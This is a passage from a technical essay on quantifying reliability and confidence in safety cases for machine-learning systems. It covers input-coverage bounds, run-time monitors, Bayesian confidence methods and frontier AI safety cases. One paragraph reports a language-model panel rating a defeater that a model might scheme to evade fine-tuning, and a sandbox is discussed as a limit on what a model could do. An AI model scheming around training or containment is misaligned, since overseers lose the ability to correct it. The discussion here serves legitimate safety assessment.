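The formula needs the share of demands, but developers often report a share of something else.

One alternative is to measure the unverified inputs by volume. The toy network ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5) exceeds its limit of 0.25 only where x1 + x2 is greater than 1.75. This corner takes up about 3% of the square in which both inputs go from 0 to 1, so a proof of the rest would cover 97% of the area. But if both inputs are usually close to 1 in service, most demands could fall in the corner.

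Another alternative is the share of test images with a certificate. One of the image classifiers in the 2026 verification competition has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, but its v is close to 0 because a new photograph will almost never fall inside one of the certified boxes. The steering network also has a v close to 0, because a real camera image is hardly ever an exact blend of two simulator frames. When v is this small, the bound is no better than testing alone. The bound is much more useful when a few measurable numbers define the verified set, as with the proofs about software libraries that hold for every input under 64 MB.

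### Weighting regions by how often the system meets them

A developer can divide the inputs more finely than into "verified" and "not verified". Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, split the input space into small cells and estimate

probability of misclassification = sum over all cells of (share of demands in the cell) × (failure rate in the cell)

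The formula (1 − v)·q is the special case with two regions, one of which has a failure rate of zero. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose cells small enough that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. In the main example, points with different labels are at least 0.004013 apart, so the researchers use squares with sides of 0.004, which makes 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate the share of demands in each cell from recorded data, using a smoothing method that spreads the weight of each recorded point over its surroundings.
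3. Try random inputs in each cell and count the misclassifications. A proof can replace this step. If it covers 90% of a cell, the developer can count the other 10% as failures, assuming that inputs are spread evenly within the cell.
4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the results.

They tested the method on three artificial datasets with two inputs.

| Dataset | Error on test data | Average failure rate, all cells equal | Average weighted by the profile |
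|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| Dense data | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |

In the main example, the network makes most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where demands are also most common. Weighting the cells by the profile therefore raises the estimate by 64%. The weighting makes little difference for the sparse dataset, which has a flatter profile.

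The test error, in the first column of numbers, is harder to explain. It is higher than the weighted average in every row and almost ten times higher for the sparse data. Yet if the test data follow the profile, as the method assumes of its data, the test error directly estimates the probability of misclassification. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' robustness. A less reassuring explanation is that, in the many cells that contain no labelled data, the method takes the network's own majority answer as the correct label. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, the method records a failure rate of zero. Sparse data leave more cells empty, which would fit the larger gap in that row. Before using the weighted average in a safety case, a developer who got these figures should find out why it is lower than the test error.

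The published upper limit for the main example, 0.004899 with 97.5% confidence, also needs checking. It follows from the researchers' formula only if 0.000004, which they list as the variance, is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the limit should be about 0.0088.

Images have too many possible cells to examine, so the researchers compress each image to a few numbers, 8 or 16 in their experiments, and estimate the profile from those. They test the network around a random sample of the recorded images. In a trial with a small ground vehicle that recognizes traffic signs, training for robustness lowered the average precision on test data from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that such a large loss can make the network less reliable overall.

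When the future profile is unknown, one suggestion is to build a substitute dataset from earlier products, expert knowledge and simulation. The developer can then re-estimate the profile during operation and watch for sudden changes.

#### Probabilistic robustness

The failure rate within a cell is closely related to probabilistic robustness, the share of random perturbations that leave the network's answer unchanged. If counterexamples make up one millionth of the cell, an ordinary verifier would correctly report that the network is not robust there, even though the network's probabilistic robustness is 0.999999. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, considers the worst case more relevant to security and the probability more relevant to safety, where a small risk may be acceptable. An attacker would look for the one bad input in a million, but sensor noise would seldom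 produce it.

Finding such rare failures by plain random sampling takes millions of runs. Multilevel splitting breaks the search into stages, for example six stages that each have a probability of one in ten, and multiplies the stage probabilities.

Averaging probabilistic robustness over the operational profile gives a figure for the whole network, but that figure does not measure accuracy. As Dong and colleagues point out, a classifier that always answers "dog" is perfectly robust. The figure also depends on which perturbations are used. Of the 15 methods that Zhao lists, 12 use random noise and only two use changes such as rotation.

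### Passing the unverified part to another tool

A verifier that reports "unknown" may have proved the property for most inputs. *Conditional Model Checking* (Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues, 2011) proposes that a verifier for ordinary programs should instead output a condition under which the program is correct. A second tool then has to check only the cases that violate the condition.

One of their examples is a program with two branches. The first counts up to 1,000,000 and then checks that the counter is at least 1,000,000. The second multiplies 5 by 6 and checks that the result is at least 5. A tool that reasons about inequalities easily proves the first check but cannot handle the multiplication, so it reports that the program is correct provided the second check holds. A tool that tracks the exact value of every variable can confirm the second check at once, but it could not have verified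 the whole program alone because it would have had to step through the loop a million times to prove the first.

The researchers tried two such analyses on 24 programs. The exact-value analysis solved none and the inequality analysis solved three. Running one after the other also solved three, because the second analysis started from the beginning. When the first analysis passed its condition to the second, the pair solved 22, and the total running time fell from about 19,000 seconds to 3,600. The benefit may be smaller elsewhere, because 18 of the 24 programs were versions of the same program.

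Most verifiers cannot take a condition as input. *Verification Artifacts in Cooperative Verification* (2019) describes a workaround in which a separate tool removes as much of the verified behaviour as it can, leaving a smaller "residual" program for any ordinary verifier to check. However, *Incorporating Data Dependencies and Properties in Difference Verification with Conditions (Technical Report)* (2023) reports that residual programs are often harder to verify than the originals, and that one verifier gave false results on ten tasks.

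The second tool can also be a test generator. *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification* (2026) describes generating tests from failed proofs. It also warns that a language model may write the wrong specification, one that makes the code provable but could keep the generator from producing some relevant tests.

Developers could do the same with neural networks. When a verifier that splits its input set runs out of time, it has often already proved the property on some of the pieces. If it outputs a list of those pieces, the developer can focus tests on the others and count the demands that fall in each group. For the toy network on the full square, the ideal condition would be "x1 + x2 is at most 1.75".

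### Monitors and fallbacks

A developer can also enforce a condition while the system is running. A monitor checks each input and, if it is outside the verified set, hands control to a fallback, such as a simpler controller that stops the vehicle. The monitor for the toy network only has to add two numbers, but a monitor for camera images may have to be a learned classifier, which will misclassify some inputs.

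The safety case then needs claims about the monitor and the fallback as well as the network. Let m be the share of outside inputs that the monitor misses, r the network's failure rate on those missed inputs, a the share of inside inputs that cause a false alarm, and f the fallback's failure rate. The probability of failure on demand is

(1 − v)·[m·r + (1 − m)·f] + v·a·f

The table uses the earlier figures of v = 0.92 and q = 0.001, with a monitor that misses 5% of outside inputs and raises a false alarm on 2% of inside ones.

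| Case | Network's failure rate on missed inputs | Fallback's failure rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | – | 0.00008 |
| Good fallback, missed inputs are typical | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.000013 |
| Good fallback, the monitor misses every input on which the network fails | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.000089 |
| Poor fallback | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00095 |

With a poor fallback, the system is almost 12 times worse than with no monitor. The monitor is also useless if it misses exactly the inputs that the network gets wrong, which could easily happen if both are neural networks trained on the same images. The developer would have to test the network on inputs that the monitor missed to claim the better figure of 0.000013. The fallback also needs tests on the inputs that will reach it, because stopping safely may be much harder in fog than on an average day.

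#### Counting the monitor's mistakes

It is hard to estimate how often a monitor is wrong. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. To classify the intervention as correct or a false alarm, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it, usually in a simulator. The resulting counts also apply only to the conditions in which the developer collected them, for example one software version on dry city streets by day.

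They then ask how much it matters if the log records the monitor's mistakes without distinguishing misses from false alarms. In their example, an assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor meets an extremely strict target and wants 95% confidence in a weaker claim. As long as the monitor makes no mistakes, both kinds of log lead to the same conclusion.

With the less detailed log, a long enough run of correct decisions after one mistake restores the assessor's confidence, but with the detailed log, the most cautious assessor's confidence can fall to zero and stay there. Suppose the mistake was a false alarm. If the assessor has assumed a minimum only for the two error rates combined, it remains possible that any monitor good enough to meet the target would never raise a false alarm, in which case this monitor is not good enough. The assessor can avoid this by justifying a small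 minimum rate for each kind of mistake. Because the less detailed log omits the type of mistake, it can support a claim that the full facts would not. A developer should therefore record the type of every mistake from the start.

### A guard on a taxiing aircraft

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, added a run-time guard to an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A neural network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line from a camera image. The guard monitors the network for activity patterns that tend to accompany errors of more than 1 m or 5 degrees. If it finds one, the system rejects the image and takes another. After too many rejections in a row, the system aborts.

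The guard accepted 9,125 of 11,108 test images, or 82.1%. The researchers grouped the network's outputs into five positions and three headings, and compared its accuracy on all images with its accuracy on accepted ones.

| Estimate | All images | Accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 62.39% | 65.78% |
| Heading | 69.99% | 76% |

The network is more accurate on the images the guard accepts than on those it rejects. Calculated from the published counts, its heading estimate was wrong for 58% of the rejected images and 24% of the accepted ones, so acceptance by the guard does not establish that the estimate is correct. The researchers could not use existing robustness checks for this network, although they note that such checks could serve as guards if they were fast enough.

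A wrong estimate does not always send the aircraft off the taxiway, because the controller can correct the course at the next step. To account for this, the researchers replaced the camera and network with a table of probabilities taken from the test images. For example, when the true heading is straight ahead, the unguarded network outputs "straight" with probability 0.675. A program called PRISM then combined the table with simple models of the controller and the aircraft, and calculated that the guard lowered both the chance of leaving the taxiway and the chance of turning too far.

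These calculations depend on generous assumptions. The model gives every image the same 17.9% chance of rejection, regardless of whether earlier images were rejected. It allows ten attempts, so the chance that all ten fail is 0.179^10, or about 3 in 100 million. But if low sun spoils one image, it will probably spoil the next nine as well. The rejection rate also varied with the aircraft's heading, from 5% to 21%.

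Accuracy varied even more with position. The network correctly recognized the centre position in 84% of images, but the far-left position in only 25%, or 30% with the guard. It was therefore least accurate at the far left, where a mistake is most dangerous. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), which studies the same kind of taxiing system, also finds that the vision component causes more safety violations near the edges of the runway.

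The table also assigns zero probability to errors that never occurred in the test images. None of the 398 far-left images led the network to report a position on the right, but by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 0.75%. The researchers calculated confidence intervals for the final results, but they left out the transitions they had never observed and could not compute beyond four steps within a two-hour limit.

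### Conservative models of perception

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, replace the single probabilities in such a table with ranges wide enough to allow for two kinds of uncertainty. Their example is a car that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle. They group the data by distance and calculate a range for the detection probability in each group:

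1. A confidence interval allows for the limited amount of data. To be 95% confident in all the intervals at once, the researchers divide the permitted 5% error among the groups. With 20 groups, each interval needs 99.75% confidence.
2. An extra margin allows for differences within a group. In one of their tests, the true detection probability falls from 62% at 30 m to 38% at 40 m. A confidence interval for the whole group would cover only the average, so they fit a smooth curve to the data and widen the interval at both ends by the amount the curve changes within the group.

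PRISM then finds the lowest and highest probability of stopping safely that is consistent with all the ranges.

The researchers tested this in the CARLA driving simulator with a widely used object detector, YOLO11. They collected 181,000 detection results in 500 drives towards a parked car at constant speed. In another 500 drives, the braking system was active and the car started 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. It crashed in 330 of them, so the true probability of stopping safely was between 30% and 38%, with 95% confidence. The full method's range contained this interval for every group width they tried. Without the extra margin, the range contained the interval only when the groups were narrow, and the range from an earlier method with no confidence intervals never contained it.

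The guarantee still depends on the fitted curve. If detection drops sharply at one distance, perhaps because of a reflection, a smooth curve may miss the drop and the margin will be too small. The 181,000 results also come from only 500 drives, about 362 per drive, and neighbouring frames look much alike. The confidence intervals treat the results as independent, so they may be too narrow. Wider groups can also make the final range too broad to be useful. A range from 10% to 90% is valid, but the developer still doesn't know whether the car is safe.

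## Putting numbers on confidence in the combined claim

The bound of 0.00008 failures per demand in the coverage example holds only if the certificate is right, and nobody can be certain of that. The developer therefore has to distinguish how often the system fails, which depends on the system and its inputs, from how sure someone is that a claim is true, which depends on that person's evidence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, illustrate this second quantity with a weather forecaster who predicts sun for tomorrow. If 19 out of 20 such forecasts came true in the past, we can be 95% confident in this one.

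If we are 79% sure of a certificate, the remaining 21% is our probability that the certificate is wrong, not the share of demands on which the system fails. If the certificate is wrong, the system might fail on half of all demands or on one in a million.

### Checking the logic first

In Assurance 2.0, nobody attaches numbers to an argument until reviewers have dealt with its defeaters and judged it sound, which means that its steps are valid and they accept its premises as true. A small example shows why. The certificate in the coverage example rules out failures on 92% of demands only if four premises are true. Suppose the developer's confidence in each is as follows:

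- The verifier is sound: 0.99.
- The proof matches the deployed system: 0.95.
- The proved property is the right one: 0.95.
- The disturbance model is realistic: 0.90.

Multiplying the four numbers gives 0.80. If the developer forgets about the disturbance model, the other three give 0.89, so the incomplete argument gets the higher score. A reviewer who checks the logic will notice that the three remaining premises don't guarantee the conclusion, but nothing in the calculation shows that a premise is missing.

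### The product and the sum of doubts

The product rule comes from the definition of conditional probability. For two claims A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

If learning that A is true doesn't change the probability of B, the last factor is P(B). Assuming the four premises are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.804.

The sum-of-doubts rule does not need that assumption. Doubt is 1 minus confidence. The conclusion loses its support only if at least one premise is false, and the probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The doubts here are 0.01, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10, which add up to 0.21, so confidence is at least 0.79. (Barrett and colleagues write that this rule assumes independence too, but the inequality holds however the premises depend on one another.)

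Confidence in all four premises also can't exceed confidence in the weakest, which is 0.90, so it lies between 0.79 and 0.90 however the premises depend on each other. It would be near 0.90 if one oversight, such as a poor understanding of fog, caused most of the doubts.

Both rules give low confidence for large arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby consider an argument with four levels, in which each claim depends on three subclaims and a side-claim. That makes 256 premises at the bottom, and if each has a confidence of 0.99, the product is below 0.08. Barrett and colleagues found that even a seven-component fragment of a safety case needs about 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% overall.

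Partly for this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either rule for general use. They choose a rule according to how the subclaims relate. The table shows how much the choice matters when three subclaims have confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| Relationship between the subclaims | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All necessary, dependence unknown | Sum of doubts | 0.55 |
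| All necessary and independent | Product | 0.612 |
| Each builds on the one before | Product of conditional confidences (0.90, 0.89, 0.95) | 0.761 |
| Each covers a separate part of the problem | Average, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.865 |
| Each supports the same claim, with total overlap | The largest | 0.90 |
| Each supports the same claim independently | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

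The weighted average can overstate confidence that the system handles every hazard. In one of their examples, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another and 10% from everything else, and the confidences are 90%, 95% and 80% respectively. The weighted average is 90.5%. This is a reasonable estimate of the probability that the system will handle the next hazard it meets, if the weights are the chances of meeting each hazard. But the claim that the system handles all the hazards can't be more probable than its least certain part, which is 80%.

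The four premises about the certificate are all necessary, so the older rules still apply to them. Bloomfield and Rushby reach the same conclusion about a case from Barrett and colleagues, in which a developer has to detect a new kind of cyberattack within a day, revise the safety case within five days and then take the AI system offline within another day. The confidences in the three steps were 48%, 81% and 56%. Each step is defined as following the previous one, so the product of 22% is exact without assuming the steps are independent.

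### What doubt about the proof does to the failure bound

The developer can now add the doubt of 0.21 to the coverage example. If the certificate is wrong and nobody has tested inside the verified set, the system could fail on every demand there, which would add 0.92 × 0.21, or 0.19, to the total. To avoid this, suppose the developer runs another 3,000 tests inside the set, without a failure:

1. Demands outside the set contribute at most 0.08 × 0.001 = 0.00008, as before.
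2. The new tests limit the failure rate inside the set to 0.001, even if the certificate is wrong.
3. Demands inside the set therefore contribute 0.92 × 0.21 × 0.001 = 0.00019.
4. The total is 0.00027.

Doubt about the proof now contributes more than twice as much to the bound as all the unverified inputs. Without any proof, 6,000 failure-free tests spread over all demands would have given a bound of 0.0005. The proof lowers that bound by 45%, compared with 84% if there were no doubt about it.

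Bloomfield and Rushby give a general formula for this kind of calculation. It adds the risk if the argument is correct to the risk if it is not, each weighted by the probability of that case. Here the sum is 0.79 × 0.00008 + 0.21 × 0.001, which again comes to 0.00027.

Among other simplifications, this arithmetic treats 0.001 as the failure rate, when it is actually an upper limit on the rate with 95% confidence. The total is therefore neither an expected rate nor a 95% bound. The developer could not get a true 95% bound from the certificate alone, because a doubt of 21% exceeds the 5% allowed. Most of the support would have to come from the tests inside the set.

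The calculation also leaves the doubt at 0.21 after 3,000 successful tests, although these should make the certificate more credible. The tests have to be real demands, and their success has to be judged independently of the proof. If the developer generates them from an unrealistic disturbance model, or checks them only against the wrong property, they will miss the same problems as the certificate.

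### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference handles the same question with fewer shortcuts. Let p be the developer's confidence that the system has no faults that could make it fail, and x its failure rate if it does have such faults. The probability that it survives n independent demands is

p + (1 − p)·(1 − x)^n

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first stays the same. A developer who is 90% sure that there are no faults can therefore claim at least a 90% chance of no failure over a period of any length, a claim that testing alone cannot support.

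Now suppose the system has passed k tests. The probability that it also handles the next m demands is the probability of passing all k + m, divided by the probability of passing the first k:

[p + (1 − p)·(1 − x)^(k+m)] / [p + (1 − p)·(1 − x)^k]

The developer doesn't know x and may have no good reason to prefer one value to another. The conservative solution is to use the x that gives the lowest answer. That x is neither very high nor very low, because a system with a very high x would probably have failed its tests already, and one with a very low x would probably survive the future demands too. Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo showed in 2013 that the worst-case prior, the most pessimistic set of initial beliefs consistent with p, puts all the doubt on a single value in between.

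For demands inside the verified set, p is 0.79 and k is 3,000. The worst x for the next 3,000 demands is about 0.00025, which gives a 94.1% probability of handling them all. For the next 27,000 demands, the worst-case probability is 84.6%, and it never falls below 79% however many demands follow.

Bloomfield and Rushby report that Strigini and Povyakalo found the probability of survival to be well above that floor when p is above 0.9 and the system has already completed more than a tenth of the total demands. When p is exactly 0.9 and the system has completed exactly a tenth of the demands, the formula gives 92.9%. With the same p and equal numbers of past and future demands, it gives 97.4%.

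This result helps explain how regulators can reasonably approve a new aircraft. They require that no catastrophic failure be expected during the whole life of all aircraft of one type. The Airbus A320 series had flown more than 150 million flights by 2019, while a new type might complete about a thousand test flights, far less than a tenth of that number. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Experience from those months then supports confidence in the next six.

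The proof matters because it supplies p. If p is zero and the assessor has no other beliefs about x, the worst-case answer is zero after any number of successful tests, because the assessor's beliefs don't rule out a failure rate close to 1.

#### When a failure occurs

Strigini and Povyakalo's version stops working after one failure. The failure shows that the system has a fault, so p no longer limits the worst case. The only remaining belief is that x is between 0 and 1, so the worst case is again a rate close to 1.

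*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to cases with failures. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into intervals and states a probability for each, for example a 1% chance that the rate is above 0.001. The paper derives the worst-case prior that fits these statements, which puts the probability for each interval on a single point. To get an answer above zero after a failure, the assessor needs evidence that the software is probably very reliable but not perfect.

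They compare this with an ordinary Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. The goal is about 99% confidence that the software will handle the next 46 demands.

| Failures seen | Demands needed, ordinary method | Demands needed, conservative method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

These conservative figures are so large because the assessor starts with very little confidence, assigning a 99.99% probability to failure rates above 0.0001. With p = 0.79 and no failures, the earlier formula requires only about 400 tests for the same goal. A credible proof can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, but not if one of the tests fails.

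Both methods assume independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* allows for correlation between tests, and finds that an assessor who starts with too little confidence can end up with even less after a long run of successes. An unbroken run could mean that the software is reliable, or that the tests were so alike that they revealed little.

### Two lines of evidence for one claim

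A developer who doubts a proof can add a second, different argument for the same claim, such as a test campaign. Each argument is called a leg. If either leg would be enough by itself, the claim can be false only if both legs are wrong. If the legs are also independent, the combined doubt is the product of their individual doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which testing provides 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis provides 90%. The combined doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so the confidence is 99.5%.

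The combined confidence depends mostly on the assumption that the legs are independent. If they overlap completely, the second leg adds nothing and the confidence stays at 95%. For two legs with 49% confidence each, assuming independence gives 74%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

Bloomfield and Rushby treat independence as a side-claim and multiply by the confidence in it. With 90% confidence in independence, their result is 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. This is too pessimistic, because the 95% from testing still holds if the legs are not independent. A fairer calculation is 0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95, or about 99%.

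The legs often share an assumption without anyone noticing. A proof compares a program with a specification, and a test campaign needs an oracle, which is whatever decides if an output is correct. Engineers usually derive the oracle from the same specification. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, the oracle has a 95% chance of being correct if the specification is correct, but only 2% if it is not. They model such dependencies with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities influence which, together with a table of probabilities for each. (They chose the numbers only for illustration, and one of the results can't be right. They report that 33% of incorrect systems would pass the tests, while their table allows at most 30%.)

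#### How good news can lower confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, used a Bayesian network to study a testing leg combined with a verification leg. A second leg that supports the claim can lower confidence in it, even though one would expect it to raise confidence, just as a backup makes a system more reliable.

An invented example with 1,000 projects shows how this can happen. The specification is correct in 900 of them and too lax in the other 100. Half the programs in each group meet their specification, but a program is safe only if it meets a correct one. An oracle derived from a correct specification raises false alarms in a fifth of the campaigns on safe programs, while an oracle derived from a lax specification never flags a program that meets that specification.

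| Specification | Program meets it | Projects | Projects with no reported test failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes (safe) | 450 | 360 |
| Right | No | 450 | 45 |
| Too lax | Yes | 50 | 50 |
| Too lax | No | 50 | 5 |

Before any evidence, the chance that a program is safe is 45%. A clean test campaign alone raises it to 360/460, or 78%, so the tests support the claim. A proof that the program meets its specification raises it from 45% to 450/500, or 90%. With both, it is 360/410, or 88%, slightly lower than with the proof alone. After the proof, the main remaining worry is that the specification is lax, and clean tests make that slightly more likely.

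A developer can make this less likely by having different people derive the oracle from the original requirements instead of the formal specification.

### Twelve methods and their counterexamples

Researchers have proposed many other ways to calculate confidence in a safety case. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of them for NASA. Five use Bayesian networks, one uses weighted averages, and the other six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which represent uncertainty separately from disbelief.

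Most of the proposals came with one worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples for ten methods, then changed the inputs to see whether the answers remained plausible. For nine methods they found a case in which they did not. (Bloomfield and Rushby write that all the methods failed, which overstates the result.)

One example is a system with two hazards. The argument is that the developer has eliminated both, and a separate item supports the claim that the hazard list is complete. With 85% confidence that the list is complete, the method gives 89.5% confidence that the system is safe. Lowering the confidence in completeness to 0.01% should invalidate the argument, but the method still gives 86.4% confidence that the system is safe.

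Averaging can also hide a weak claim. Two subclaims with confidences of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If someone splits the first into ten subclaims, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% with no new evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 avoids these results because reviewers check soundness first. Nobody would accept a hazard list as true with only 0.01% confidence in it, so reviewers would never do the calculation. If confidence in the list is 85%, their method multiplies by that figure and gives 76.5%, which is sensible. They consider the splitting example contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign would provide less confidence than the whole.

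The reply works for extreme cases but not for moderate ones. Suppose an argument has 20 equally weighted subclaims, 19 with 99% confidence and one with 80%. Reviewers might well accept all 20 as true, and the average confidence would be about 98%. But if the conclusion needs all 20 to be true, its probability is at most 80%. The soundness check can't catch this error, because the mistake is using an average to combine the subclaims.

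Graydon and Holloway's broader objection also remains. They wanted controlled experiments or historical studies showing that a method gives trustworthy answers when safety engineers use it, and better responses to their counterexamples do not provide that evidence.

### Asking a panel of language models

Every rule so far needs numbers for the lowest-level premises, and experts may give very different ones. Barrett and colleagues tried to use language models to make this step reproducible. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own.

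The panel consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, which played 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. It ran for up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final answer gave more weight to members whose estimates had changed little between rounds.

The researchers first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the site's human forecasters and was better calibrated on these questions, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events occurred. The researchers then asked it about eight defeaters in a safety case about cyberattacks. It put seven between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning, at 19%. The standard deviations were 4 to 7 points.

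The small spread shows that the procedure gives repeatable answers, but not that they are right. Fifty copies of one model share its training and its blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 separate experts. Weighting by stability also gives more influence to panel members whose answers don't change. It is hard to know what 71% means for a statement like "cyber risks may outpace monitoring", because the word "may" makes it true in almost any circumstances.

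GPT-4o-mini is several generations old, and current models are much better forecasters. A harder problem is that Metaculus questions eventually get answers, whereas nobody may ever find out whether a disturbance model was realistic enough. A good record on Metaculus questions is only weak evidence of good judgment about a disturbance model's realism. For now, a panel like this is more useful for finding disagreements that people should investigate than for supplying numbers to a safety case.

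### When to give a number and when to give a ranked list

Bloomfield and Rushby cite two disasters that show the dangers of expressing confidence in words and in numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, people interpreted the words "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, managers relied on numerical risk estimates even though engineers had serious concerns about how seals would perform in the cold.

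A number is useful when its inputs come from data, such as test results or a verifier's record on problems with known answers, or when the decision depends on a numerical target. Numbers can also help in comparing two versions of the same argument. The developer should always report the inputs and the rule used to combine them along with the result.

If some of the inputs are guesses, the developer can check whether the decision would change within a plausible range. In the coverage example, the weakest input is the 0.90 for the disturbance model. At 0.99 the total bound would be 0.00019, and at 0.50 it would be 0.00064, which is worse than the 0.0005 from 6,000 tests with no proof. The proof-based plan is better only while the total doubt is below about 46%. If the developer can't rule out a larger doubt, reporting only 0.00027 would mislead the decision-maker.

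In that case a ranked list of doubts is more useful. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by their effect on confidence, their effect on the logic of the argument, the probability that they are right, and the effort needed to resolve them. For the certificate, the list might look like this:

| Doubt | Contribution to the bound | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The disturbance model is unrealistic | 0.000092 | Compare it with recordings of real disturbances |
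| The proof does not match the deployed system | 0.000046 | Compare the hashes and the preprocessing |
| The property is the wrong one | 0.000046 | Ask someone else to derive it from the hazards |
| The verifier is unsound | 0.000009 | Run an independent proof checker |

The order stays the same if all the doubts are too high or too low by the same factor, so the list can be right even when the total is wrong. The developer should still start with the second row, because comparing hashes takes minutes, and then put most of the remaining effort into the first row. A better verifier would hardly change the result.

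## Reviewing frontier AI safety cases built on partial evidence

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, also write safety cases. They have no certificate for the behaviour of a whole model, so they must rely on weaker evidence. Reviewers can still ask what the evidence covers and whether it covers as much as the developer claims.

### What evidence exists for large language models

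Most of the evidence comes from running a model on tasks that the developer chose. Researchers have also proved a few properties of very small models and of isolated parts of larger ones.

Other proofs are about the ordinary software around a model, such as the libraries that Claude helped to verify. ARIA, a British government research agency, says on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that eight projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware correct. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. A proof that a sandbox blocks network access would be very useful because it would hold whatever the model inside tried to do. But it wouldn't cover harm the model could do with the access it is supposed to have.

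#### Compact proofs and what they bound

The best-known attempt to prove something about a language model's overall performance began with a toy task: finding the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, to do this. Running a network on all of the about 16.8 million possible inputs gives a valid proof of its exact accuracy, but the proof is very long.

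The researchers shortened the proof by working out how the networks do the task. A network puts about 3.4 times as much attention on a number as on the next smaller one, then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. One proof therefore checks only inputs with at most three different numbers and assumes the worst about their order. Shorter proofs use more of this explanation of the network and make worst-case assumptions about whatever it leaves out.

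| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved minimum accuracy, average of 151 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Use the fuller explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| A similar proof with cruder limits on the unexplained parts | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

These are limits on average accuracy when every input is equally likely. A minimum of 95.31% allows wrong answers on up to 787,000 of the inputs. If users mostly sent those inputs, the network could be wrong most of the time even though the theorem is true. Gross and colleagues note that their method extends to other distributions, so a developer could redo the calculation for the operational profile.

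The method has not yet scaled to real language models. Some parts of a network look like noise, and a proof has to assume that the noise combines in the worst possible way. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for how the error grows from layer to layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before the layer) + new error in the layer

K limits how much the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and every layer adds up to 0.1 of error, the bound on the total error is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and about 102 after ten, even if the actual error stays small.

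Earlier compact proofs had to be written by hand for each model and task. The 2026 paper shows how, in principle, to build one from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity at many layers into shared features. On a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, this method gave informative limits for single layers but not for the whole model. For now, it is more useful for judging explanations than for safety cases. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for that purpose, because a more accurate explanation gives a tighter limit and a simpler one gives a shorter proof.

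Other proofs about transformers are just as narrow. The GPT-2-scale proof in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* covers 1,280 prompts and compares only two possible next tokens, the single and double quotation marks. The property would still hold if the model preferred another token to both. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends findings about one input to a neighbourhood around it. Its multi-layer proofs cover at most four layers, on a synthetic network, and the paper does not cover word substitutions, which users make when they rephrase a prompt.

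### From a proved set to a tested set

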